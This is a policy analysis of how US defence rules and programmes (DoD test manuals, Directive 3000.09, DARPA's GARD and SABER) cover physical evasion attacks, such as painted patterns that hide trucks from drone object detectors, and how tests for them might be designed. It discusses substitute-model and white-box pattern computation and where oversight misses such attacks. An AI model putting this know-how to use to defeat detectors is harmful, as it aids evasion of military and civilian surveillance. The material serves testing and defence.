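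Whether "cybersecurity" covers the paint depends more on interpretation. The narrow meaning of integrity, which the department has formally adopted, is a strong argument against including it. But other parts of Instruction 8500.01 support including it. They require the department to manage weaknesses or flaws inherent in its information technology, along with vulnerabilities caused by faulty design, and a detector that overlooks striped trucks has such a weakness.

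The instruction also calls for operational resilience, which includes the ability to resist or adapt to an adverse occurrence that could stop a system from performing its mission. Officials could use the existing wording to justify having cybersecurity staff deal with painted trucks, but it does not require them to do so. They could also justify excluding the trucks, because cyberspace defence, under the same instruction, concerns threats that have breached or threaten to breach security measures.

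Changing the definition would not make the tools detect the attack. If the department classified painting a truck as a cyber attack, the fingerprints would still match and the log would still show an empty road. A unit can compare its camera with radar, or test its detector on striped trucks, without a new definition, and the Pentagon's test manual already has a clause on evasion.

The tools are therefore the more immediate problem, though definitions influence which tools people build. Security staff whose duties and budgets follow the narrow meaning of integrity have little reason to pay for checking whether a detector's outputs are correct. How much this matters depends on which offices apply the definitions.

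### What a wide definition would cost

Under the simplest broad definition, a cyber attack would be any change to an object or scene that makes an enemy computer give a wrong answer. This would cover zebra stripes and printed patches, but also nets, smoke, mud and dummy tanks. Whether a net counted would depend on the software in the enemy's drones, so hanging the same net could become a cyber attack after the enemy updated that software.

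Classifying paint as a cyber attack would create practical difficulties for the US armed forces. Joint doctrine treats cyberspace attack as a form of fires, the military term for using weapons or other means to create effects on a target. Olson and colleagues explain that cyber operations have their own restrictions largely because of their risks. Jamming usually affects a limited area, whereas the effects of a cyber operation can depend more on how systems are connected than on where they are. Paint affects only the sensors that can see it, so requiring a commander to get cyber attack approval before camouflaging a truck would guard against a risk that paint does not pose.

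Instruction 8500.01 requires users to report all cybersecurity-related events immediately. If those events included every vehicle that a detector missed because of a net or some mud, reports of actual break-ins could get lost among the rest.

If courts treated physical evasion as hacking, civilians who want to avoid surveillance could be prosecuted. Calo and colleagues compare the defaced stop sign with a shoplifter whose makeup prevents a shop's cameras from recognising her. Both mislead a model by changing its camera's input, so a court that called the first case hacking would have trouble excluding the second. Physical harm does not reliably distinguish the cases, because a misread sign does not always cause an accident. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also has fewer harm requirements when the computer belongs to the government and serves national security, so on this reading, wearing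 such makeup at an airport could become an offence.

The act also punishes attempts. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers. They worry about researchers too, because the act has no exemption for security research. A person who tested stickers on a real car to check its safety could face the same charge as someone who wanted it to crash.

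A narrower definition could cover only patterns that someone computed against a model. This would exclude nets and mud, and probably most makeup. But it would also exclude stripes painted by hand, even if they hid the truck just as well. The drone's owner needs protection from both kinds of pattern.

The Army has had similar trouble separating cyber operations from electromagnetic attack. According to Olson and colleagues, earlier studies tried tests such as whether an action executed code or how many devices its effect passed through, but difficult cases kept requiring new terms, which added complexity without making the line clearer. They concluded that a clear line was infeasible and proposed describing each action by how its effect reaches the target, how far it spreads and how much of it is fixed in advance. In these terms, the paint's effect reaches the detector through reflected light,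 extends only to drones with the truck in view, and stays the same until someone repaints the truck.

Lawmakers and armed forces could avoid much of this problem by separating the duty to defend a system from the definition of an attack. Calo and colleagues suggest this for consumer products. The US Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor security, could treat weak resistance to known tricks as an unfair practice without classifying those tricks as hacking. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act similarly places duties on a system's provider and creates no offence for the person who tricks the system. A similar military rule would require a drone's developers to find out which paint schemes defeat its detector, and would leave soldiers free to camouflage their own trucks.

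## Who the written rules make responsible

On paper, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires testers to include evasion attacks when they evaluate systems that use AI. The rules give much of the work to the program manager, the official who runs a system's development and purchase. But they don't specify who must turn an enemy's new paint scheme into a test, or how soon.

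The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it in July 2026, with its original date and no changes. Unless the department has replaced it since, it remains in force in December 2026.

### What testers must do and what they may do

The manual governs two kinds of testing. Operational test and evaluation checks whether a system does its job in realistic use. Live fire testing got its name from firing real weapons at vehicles and aircraft, but the department now uses the term for tests of survivability and lethality against many kinds of threat, including cyber attack and jamming.

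Paragraph 3.4, the evasion clause, concerns live fire testing. Testers must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". They must also consider how a system's data, model and sensing give attackers more to target.

The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it fails in its function or produces inaccurate results. It gives fooling automated detection systems as an example. The definition requires no action in cyberspace, so it includes zebra stripes painted on a truck to hide it from a drone's detector. It excludes mud that happens to cover the truck, because nobody put the mud there to deceive a model.

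A test team could still comply without painting a truck, by altering the pixels of stored pictures, counting the detector's mistakes and reporting that it had included evasion. The clause on sensing points towards tests with real objects, but testers only have to "consider" it. They would learn little from a purely digital test about how the detector handles printed patterns or hand-painted stripes.

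Other paragraphs also bear on the painted truck, with varying force.

| Paragraph | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Methods for measuring a model's performance, with robustness against adversarial inputs as one example | Testing "will involve" such methods |
| 3.2 | Independent test data with out-of-distribution examples | Required |
| 3.2 | The model's performance during adversarial attacks | Evaluation "may include" it |
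| 3.3 | Security, with weaknesses in contested cyberspace as the example | Required |
| 3.4 | Evasion | Required |
| 3.4 | The attack surface of the system's sensing | Testers must consider it |

The "may" in the third row matters because testing the model alone is the fastest way to find a weakness. A team can run a detector on thousands of pictures with different patterns in the time it takes to prepare one flight. Testing the whole drone is more realistic, but an alert operator can make up for a bad detector, so its faults can go unnoticed.

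The requirement in the second row may do more to address hand-painted stripes than the clauses on attacks. Testers must keep test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, to check whether the model still works when conditions change. Testers could add trucks in odd colours without first deciding whether odd colours are an attack. But they choose the examples, so they could instead meet the requirement with snow, dust and unfamiliar terrain.

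Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI" until the department has mature procedures for testing them. The manual covers ordinary object detectors because they learn from labelled pictures. A general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures would probably count as generative AI and be excluded. Camouflage also fooled such models in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, so an army that used one to double-check its detector would be adding a vulnerable part that this manual doesn't require anyone to test.

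### Painted trucks in ordinary weapons tests

The department issued a companion volume on the same day, *DoD Manual 5000.99, Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which provides another reason, unrelated to AI, to test an attack drone on painted trucks.

For any offensive system, planners must evaluate how the enemy's countermeasures, defences and tactics reduce the weapon's effect. The test plan must also address the enemy's signature management, which is how it controls the way its equipment appears to sensors, for example by painting a truck. This requirement would apply even if a pilot chose every target by eye, so nobody has to decide whether the paint is a cyber attack, an adversarial example or camouflage.

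However, lethality testing covers only offensive systems. An unarmed surveillance drone that reports truck positions to artillery could miss just as many trucks as an armed system, and the evasion clause in the other manual matters much more for the unarmed drone.

Manual 5000.99 covers threats to AI itself only briefly. The AI entry in its table of attack surfaces tells testers to consider adversarial attacks on AI and data, and gives data poisoning as the example. It adds "altered analytics and other attacks", which could include physical attacks that use paint, but a tester would probably think first of data tampering.

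The manual is more specific about testing in other fields. It provides for red teams (testers who act as the attacker) in cyberspace, and for certified teams to create hostile conditions in the electromagnetic spectrum. It also calls for experts in "AI-based threats", but that phrase more naturally describes enemy weapons that use AI than an attack made with white paint. There is no equivalent team to attack a detector through its camera. A program manager who wants one would have to assemble it from people who understand optimisation, printing and vehicles, and then justify the expense.

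### Decoys and countermeasures in the autonomous weapons directive

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. Its list of possible causes includes both enemy cyber attacks and decoys, along with jamming, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures. A weapon's loss of function can therefore count as a failure whether the enemy hacked its computer or deceived it with a decoy.

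The directive also requires the heads of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies to design weapons with AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. Painting stripes on trucks is a very realistic countermeasure because it requires only paint and a brush.

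Under the restriction at the end of the definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a pattern makes a drone attack a civilian bus, that is clearly an unintended engagement, and a strike on a decoy probably is too. But a drone that overlooks every striped truck and attacks nothing causes no unintended engagement. It fails only by the standard of its mission objectives, so the policy protects less against hiding than against wrongful strikes. This priority makes sense in a policy written largely to prevent accidents, but most of the experiments with patches and camouflage tried to hide objects.

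The directive does more about response speed. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. If an autonomous weapon needs senior officials' approval, they must verify before fielding that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. These requirements address Schuyler Moore's worry about slow retraining, raised over the tyres on Russian bombers. But the directive sets no time limit, so "rapidly" could mean a day or half a year.

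A variant of an approved autonomous weapon must go back to those officials for a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. A few new stripes on enemy vehicles would hardly qualify, but a change from plain trucks to widespread computed camouflage might. An enemy is most likely to change its paint when there is an urgent military need for the weapon, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in those circumstances.

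Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It applies to an attack drone that picks out trucks, but it may not apply to separate software that searches surveillance images and sends a list of trucks to an operator. Both can make the same mistake, with the same consequence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing a gap of this kind by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself.

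### Supplying the pattern, repairing the model and watching for the next one

Suppose striped trucks appear on roads that a US attack drone is searching. The table shows who has a role in the response under the two manuals and the directive.

| Task | Who has it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Issue guidance on testing AI | Chief digital and AI officer | Which patterns to test |
| Coordinate tests with the cybersecurity programme | Chief information officer | Whether that programme includes paint |
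| Obtain the threat for testing | Live fire working group, with an intelligence organisation | Who computes patterns that no enemy has used yet |
| Run the tests | Operational test agency and live fire organisations | How many patterns are enough |
| Approve the test plans | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for large programmes and others on an oversight list | How strictly the service reviews the rest |
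| Pay for repairs and retests | Program manager | The deadline |
| Monitor the drone in service | The service that owns it, with help from the testers | Who looks for trucks the detector missed |

The live fire working group, which brings together testers, users and specialists, has to start the search for a pattern. Under Manual 5000.99, it must ask an intelligence organisation for help analysing threats, developing material for the tests and setting criteria for accepting a stand-in for the real threat. This works well for an enemy missile, because intelligence staff can learn what it does and engineers can build an imitation that will stay useful for years.

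A painted pattern may change within days. The most harmful pattern for a particular detector may also not exist yet, so an intelligence organisation could not find it and testers would have to compute it themselves.

Testers could get the information they need to compute a hostile pattern and print it. Manual 5000.101 makes the program manager responsible for giving them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations must also work with the manager on contract terms that secure access to the trained parameters. That amounts to white-box knowledge, far more than a truck crew could expect to have. But the manual's stated purpose for this access is to evaluate the model and check the developer's results, and it contains no explicit instruction to use the parameters to create a hostile pattern.

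If one person is responsible for the problem, it is the program manager, who must make money and time available to fix what testers find and then test again. Manual 5000.101 also requires the manager to have a strategy for reducing the risk that input data encountered in operation will adversely affect the model's behaviour. This duty fits the painted truck better than any of the security clauses because it applies whether the harmful input comes from a hacker, a painter or a snowstorm. The manager therefore can't ignore the stripes on the grounds that they aren't a cyber attack.

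The manager must have a strategy, but the manual does not specify how well the drone must perform against unfamiliar paint. For systems already in service, Manual 5000.99 makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for processes to remedy vulnerabilities. Officials could treat a detector that misses striped trucks as vulnerable, or they could decide, with much less work for themselves, that it performs within its stated limits on trucks it was never built to find.

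Monitoring is the hardest task. The service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring that identifies when changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more testing. The program manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests, and the testers must help the service detect data drift, a shift in the inputs away from the model's training data.

Drift monitoring is better at detecting a change of season than new paint on a truck. A truck 40 pixels long and 15 pixels high covers 600 pixels, about 0.03 percent of a two-million-pixel high-definition frame, while snow changes most of the frame. A monitor that compares the overall colours of frames would detect the snow at once and almost certainly miss the truck. A monitor that examines only the objects the detector reports would also miss the truck, because the detector never reported it.

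To find the miss, someone has to compare the detector's output with a second source, such as radar or a person who reviews a sample of the raw video. Suppose a reviewer watches 2 percent of the footage, chosen at random in short clips, and always recognises a striped truck. If 50 such trucks pass in a week, each in a different clip, the reviewer has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98^50). With five trucks, the chance is only about 10 percent. Even a modest review would therefore catch a common paint scheme fairly soon, but would probably take much longer to catch a rare one. The rules on monitoring are general enough to be read as either requiring such a review or letting a programme do without one.

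### The part of the cybersecurity officials

Both test manuals direct the chief information officer, who is responsible for the department's cybersecurity policy, to coordinate testing with the cybersecurity programme, but neither makes the office responsible for whether a detector's output is correct. Given the narrow meaning of integrity in that programme, the office's staff could reasonably treat attacks that use paint as someone else's responsibility.

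The newest test rule keeps the same division. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* took effect in February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes not yet part of a purchasing programme. Testers must produce data on whether a system can prevent "cyberspace events" from disabling its critical functions, detect anomalies that such events cause, and recover. They gather this data by using the tactics of cyberspace attackers.

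The manual also requires a search for "other system faults", and a determined tester could count a perception failure caused by stripes as one. But the manual explicitly leaves survivability and operational testing in place. Even if a drone passed every cyber test, its program manager would still have to test it against evasion attacks under the older manual.

The cyber manual is more definite about intelligence than the AI test manual. It requires the under secretary for intelligence and security to develop, institute and enforce cyberspace threat intelligence support for developmental testing. Under the AI test manual, the same official oversees intelligence support and advises the test director. A request for intelligence on hackers' latest methods therefore has a stronger rule behind it than a request for intelligence on the latest paint an enemy is using.

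The chief digital and AI officer has the most relevant expertise but mainly an advisory role. The officer issues guidance and methods for testing AI and, under Directive 3000.09, monitors the AI in autonomous weapons and advises the secretary. Since at least the February manual, the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing. This could make it easier to include evasion in tests during development, when retraining is cheap. The department's guidebook for that stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also stresses that early testing can prevent costly rework. But programmes don't have to follow the guidebook.

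### Whether the problem needs a new owner

Armies already assign camouflage and deception to specialists, who hide vehicles and build decoys, and to intelligence analysts, who learn to see through the enemy's. Weapons testers have dealt with smoke, nets and flares for decades. One view is that a striped truck is just another countermeasure, and that a special office for attacks on detectors would only add another body to consult. The passages on signature management and enemy countermeasures support this view, because they already cover paint in the testing of an attack drone.

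The specialists who hide US vehicles have the opposite task from those who must find enemy ones, and neither group retrains models. An analyst who notices stripes can warn other analysts the same day. The detector stays the same until someone collects and labels pictures, retrains the model, tests it and installs the new version. Manual 5000.99 requires the working group to request intelligence support and to update its risk assessment as threats change, but it does not require an analyst who sees a new pattern to send the pictures to the program manager unasked.

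A second argument is that ordinary cyber attacks are the more practical threat to military AI, so limited money should go to defending against them first. An intruder who alters a model before the developer signs and distributes it could affect every drone that runs that version, in any weather and from any angle, while someone painting trucks to fool the model has to paint each one. RAND's low estimate of the risk from attacks that hide objects also supports this argument.

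This is a good argument about the damage a single success could do, but it is less convincing about how often attacks will happen. Breaking into a developer's network takes skill and may fail, whereas Russian crews needed only paint, and apparently used it within weeks of the first heavy losses on the southern roads. RAND's result is also much weaker for small drones than for satellites. Protection against intruders does not make the detector any less likely to miss a striped truck. An official could therefore spend most of the budget on preventing break-ins and still pay for an afternoon of testing with such a truck, which costs very little in comparison.

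### Rules and offices under revision

Several of these assignments may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the update as still to come. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

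Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that rapidly updating the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could endanger US and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the timetable was among the concerns.

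A few phrases in the directive matter most for physical evasion. If the new version still required rapid reprogramming but no longer required tests to include realistic countermeasures, developers could retrain systems quickly but would have less reason to find out what to retrain them on. Annual reviews could help, since enemy methods change faster than a directive that goes years without revision. Reviews would still be far too slow to deal with individual paint schemes, which the programmes would have to handle.

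The directive tells the services to design cyber survivability and resilience in line with the manual for the joint requirements process, through which the armed forces agreed on what new systems must be able to do. A new process replaced that one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university. A requirement that a drone be able to find repainted trucks would have to go through the new process, and developers generally build what the requirements specify.

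Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, also reports that Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The portfolio manager could pay for a shared collection of enemy patterns, which no single programme has much reason to build for the others. A command that uses the drones could send back pictures of what the drones missed. Unless an order assigns both tasks, the new offices could just add more people who are each responsible for part of the problem.

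Congress can also assign duties by law, and earlier defence authorisation acts are among the legal foundations of the test manuals. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a newer attempt to legislate, but these rules bind no programme unless Congress passes them. The authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the UK defence ministry's JSP 936 and NATO's AI strategy also deal with military AI. A duty missing from the Pentagon's manuals may exist elsewhere, and the obligations for an allied drone may differ from those for a US drone searching the same road.

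## What has been tested, and what an adequate test needs

The Pentagon's AI test manual has required testers to include evasion since December 2024. It is hard to find out whether any of them has tested it physically, for example by flying a drone over a painted truck to see if the drone's detector still works.

### What the public record can show

The obvious place to look for such tests is the annual report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, appears to be the latest edition and summarises tests from the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. A summary cannot settle what has been tested, because a programme could have tested its detector on striped trucks and taken up one line in the report, or none. DOT&E has also removed the links to 25 years of older reports, according to POGO, a US watchdog group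 that keeps copies.

DARPA's public pages and its contractors' announcements describe no completed physical evasion test of a fielded US system. Someone may have run one without publishing it.

The best evidence that nobody had run an adequate test by early 2025 is *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for companies that wanted to bid for work. SABER is a DARPA programme to attack military AI in field exercises. Its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told the companies that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. He said that the Defense Department had no testing ground for it and that no organisation had proper guidelines for certifying the teams. Cyber testers worked through six phases that ended in a full simulated attack, while AI security testing stopped after the third, the search for isolated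 vulnerabilities.

Bastian was presenting a programme meant to fill this gap, so he had a reason to describe the gap starkly. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, describes it more mildly as a "limited ability" to assess deployed systems. But DOT&E was one of his partners, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, so he would probably have heard of such a test. His briefing came only three months after the manual took effect and cannot show what testers have done since.

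Tests may also be secret. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that people need a Secret clearance to take part in the exercises, and that DARPA must approve any publication. As SABER gets under way, a lack of published results becomes weaker evidence that nobody is testing. The department could remove the doubt by publishing the date of a test, the number of flights and what the attackers knew, without naming the drone or showing the pattern.

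### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

A National Academies committee advised the US Air Force on testing AI. Its chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), treats access through computer networks as the most likely danger. The committee wanted testers to add attacks on the AI component to their usual cybersecurity tests, and called strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks.

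The committee did not think that a secure network also protects a drone's detector. It warned that an enemy could still use camouflage, concealment or deception against a well-defended system, and asked for red-team research in two scenarios. In one, the enemy breaks into the network first. In the other, the enemy never breaches it and relies on camouflage and concealment, as a truck crew does.

Some of the committee's other advice is less suited to attacks that use paint. It recommended "zero trust", which repeatedly verifies the identity of every user, device and data source, and expected this to deal with most attacks on a deployed system, partly by authenticating the sensors. But an authenticated drone camera would still send an accurate image of a truck painted with stripes.

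The committee also found that attacks which need free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system, but it noted that an attacker can compute a pattern on a more accessible model and transfer it. It criticised the research of the time because experimenters used standard image datasets that cannot simulate an attack in the field, and because defences built for known attacks did not stop new ones. Both criticisms still apply to much of the work since.

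According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024, the office finished resolving comments on the AI test manual that year. Developmental testers received two guidebooks in 2025, and DARPA began looking for companies to form SABER's red team. Of the steps that followed the committee's request, SABER comes closest to what it had asked for, an exercise that involves no breach, although SABER's attackers may also use cyber and electronic means.

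### GARD's tools

DARPA had started with defences. Existing defences worked against particular attacks that their designers had in mind, and researchers in DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) were to find some that worked against broad categories of attack (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's example of an attack was an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit.

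Most of the results that DARPA's *GARD* lists are tools for other researchers. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can test a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides attack and defence methods, and the APRICOT data set supports research on physical patches and object detectors. DARPA handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

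With these tools, a developer can find out in a day whether a new detector fails against old patches. If it does, there is little sense in paying for flights. A pass is only limited evidence, because a fixed collection cannot contain a pattern computed against a model trained later. A virtual testbed also leaves out real dust, glare and distance.

### SABER's field exercises

SABER tests attacks outdoors. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, so the findings may not carry over to real operations. Bastian planned two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

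| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Its task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Its sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, perhaps also thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed or fail |

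Several features make this a better test than most published trials. Each event lasts at least seven days. The attackers work with four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which appears to mean that they cannot even query the model. They have to consider several sensors at once, and they can print patches, break into a data feed or jam a signal. DARPA counts the effect on a human supervisor's decisions as well as on the system.

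DARPA also avoids the definitional problem that leaves painted trucks outside most US rules on cyber attack, because it sorts attacks by their effect. A patch placed in the landscape is in scope if it makes the AI fail, and so is a break-in that corrupts the camera's images, but a break-in that only disables the command post is not.

The programme's main score, R, can rise even when an attack reduces the system's performance no further. The formula is R = 1/(a × P + b × T + c × C), where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. For example, if the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows the ground vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, then P is 0.6 and R is 1.88. If the team finds a cheaper way to make the same attack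 and C drops to 0.2, R rises to 2.31. That 23 percent increase would meet the 20 percent target for the third experiment, yet the vehicle still drives at 12 kilometres an hour. Rewarding lower cost is a sensible way to judge a red team, because cheap attacks are more likely to happen, but if DARPA published only R, readers could not work out how often a detector misses a truck.

The first exercise is also about driving rather than finding targets. The second, which involves a drone on a reconnaissance mission, is much closer to the case of the striped truck.

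The work seems to have started in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the notice of an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives the award's value as $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said it was leading the development of physical-world attacks.

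SIGNAL Media describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If planning began in February 2026, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. If it began with Kitware's contract, both would run about three months later. Either way, the drone exercise would start after December 2026. No results from SABER appear to be public.

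SABER's red team gives feedback to the people who run the vehicle and the drone, but the programme does not include making those systems more robust.

### Fewer people to check the tests

While DARPA was preparing SABER, DOT&E, the office that judges operational tests, was shrinking. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. GAO found that the cuts limited how deeply and widely DOT&E could oversee weapons. Some remaining officers had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both.

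Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of the fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps. A new AI-guided drone could well be bought through one of these programmes.

The services run most tests themselves, so an Army or Air Force team can still paint a truck for a test despite the cuts. The cuts are more likely to weaken DOT&E's reviews of test plans. If a team plans to test evasion only on stored pictures, the reviewing officer needs to know something about detectors to ask why nobody will fly over a real vehicle. An officer who has too many programmes, or whose field is ships, may let the plan pass.

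One DOT&E unit, TETRA, does work that fits the problem. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, TETRA certifies physical and digital stand-ins for enemy threats and targets, and helps develop ways to test teams of people and AI-enabled machines. It could judge whether a painted truck fairly imitates what an enemy would do. It is not clear how the cuts affected TETRA.

The AI office, which received GARD's tools, and the developmental testers who wrote the 2025 guidebooks now come under the same under secretary. This could make it easier to combine the tools with the guidebooks' testing advice, but the arrangement adds no staff for that work.

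### What the guidebooks advise

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason is that small changes in the input can change the output. Another is that developers change the systems quickly, so testers cannot easily generalise from one test to the next.

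The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) warns that "small but clever adversarial changes" to a learned component's input can easily deceive it, and that an autonomous system may have no operator to notice that something looks wrong. Few proven test techniques exist for these weaknesses. The department recommends attacking a system repeatedly during development, with varied methods that change as testers learn more about it. It also recommends that red teams keep attacking the system after it enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are rare.

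This is good advice, and a programme that followed all of it would learn a great deal about its detector. But the guidebook's section on adversarial testing does not specify how many patterns to try, at what distance, or what to compare them with, and the one paper it recommends for further reading is about generating tests in simulation. It also leaves out software that only advises a person and takes no physical action, such as a detector that marks trucks on an analyst's screen.

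The department briefly suggests that programmes write down, before they deploy a system, how much risk they will tolerate and which behaviour is acceptable. This matters because a team that has not decided in advance how many striped trucks a drone may miss can easily call any result acceptable.

### A test with five trucks

Suppose a military service wants to know how well a drone finds trucks that an enemy has painted to deceive it. The service parks five trucks of the same type along a road.

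| Paint | What the designer knew about the model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain green | – | How often the drone finds an ordinary truck |
| Random pattern in the same colours as the computed ones | Nothing | The effect of any unfamiliar paint |
| Hand-painted stripes | Nothing | What a crew can do with a brush |
| Pattern computed on a substitute model | Nothing beyond public information | What a skilled enemy could do |
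| Pattern computed on the drone's own model | Everything | What an enemy could do after stealing the model |

The drone flies along the road 60 times, using the same camera, height and speed as in service. Between flights, the testers change the order of the trucks and sometimes remove a few, so that a shady parking place does not favour one pattern. They also spread the flights over different hours and days.

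Suppose the detector finds the green truck on 54 flights, the truck with the random pattern on 48 and the truck with the white-box pattern on 24. The white-box pattern led to 30 fewer detections than the green truck, but the random pattern led to 6 fewer, so at most 24 of the 30 are due to the computation. The outdoor trial in Adelaide had no random pattern, so the testers could not separate the effect of the computation from the effect of random paint.

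Sixty flights are enough to show a large effect but not a small one, since a drop from 54 to 48 could easily be chance. The testers would need about 200 flights to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop from 90 to 80 percent.

Height matters as much as the number of flights, so the service should test at the distances where its drones search and where they begin an attack. If the drone has a thermal camera, it should be switched on, and some flights should take place after dark.

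The testers should record two results for every truck: whether the detector reported it, and whether the operator and the detector together found it. The US think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component may not match its performance in operations. The detector's own result matters most if the service later lets the drone search alone. The operators should not know which trucks are on the road, because people who expect a painted truck look harder than people six hours into an ordinary patrol. Some stretches of road should be empty, because only those show how often the team reports trucks that aren't there.

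### How many flights without a miss

Suppose the service wants to claim that the detector misses trucks with a certain pattern less than 5 percent of the time. If the true miss rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of finding the truck on every one of n independent flights would be 0.95^n, which is 0.051 for 58 flights and 0.048 for 59. So if the detector finds the truck on all 59 flights, the service can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

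| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed with no miss | Flights needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring 59 flights without a miss can reject a good detector. One with a true miss rate of 2 percent of trucks meets the 5 percent limit but would pass this test only about 30 percent of the time. To make such rejections less likely, a service should plan more flights and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept.

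The flights also have to be independent. Frames from a single video are not, and even separate flights on one sunny afternoon share the same weather. If testers fly six times a day for ten days and the result depends almost entirely on the day's light, they have little more than ten independent trials. From ten trials without a miss, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

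### An enemy who picks the worst pattern

The 5 percent figure applies only to the pattern on the truck. To cover more patterns, the testers could draw 59 at random from a large collection and fly over each once. If the detector found every truck, they could claim an average failure rate below 5 percent across the collection, but that average is of little use against an enemy who does not choose patterns at random.

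Suppose ten of the 1,000 paint schemes in the collection always hide the truck and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 1 percent, so the claim would be true. A random sample of 59 schemes has about a 54 percent chance of containing none of the ten. An enemy who finds one of the ten can paint it on every truck, and the detector will miss them all. The enemy might find it by computing patterns on a substitute model, or by noticing which trucks come back.

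A larger sample helps only a little, because there is no finite list of real paint schemes. Computed patterns are also so unusual that a random draw would almost never produce one.

Testers therefore have to search for the most harmful pattern, as an enemy would. They give a red team a stated level of knowledge, a budget and a deadline, and the team computes patterns, tries them in simulation and tests the best ones outdoors. The final result must come from new flights. If the team tries 20 patterns on five flights each and picks the most harmful, part of that pattern's success is probably luck, and the new flights will show how much.

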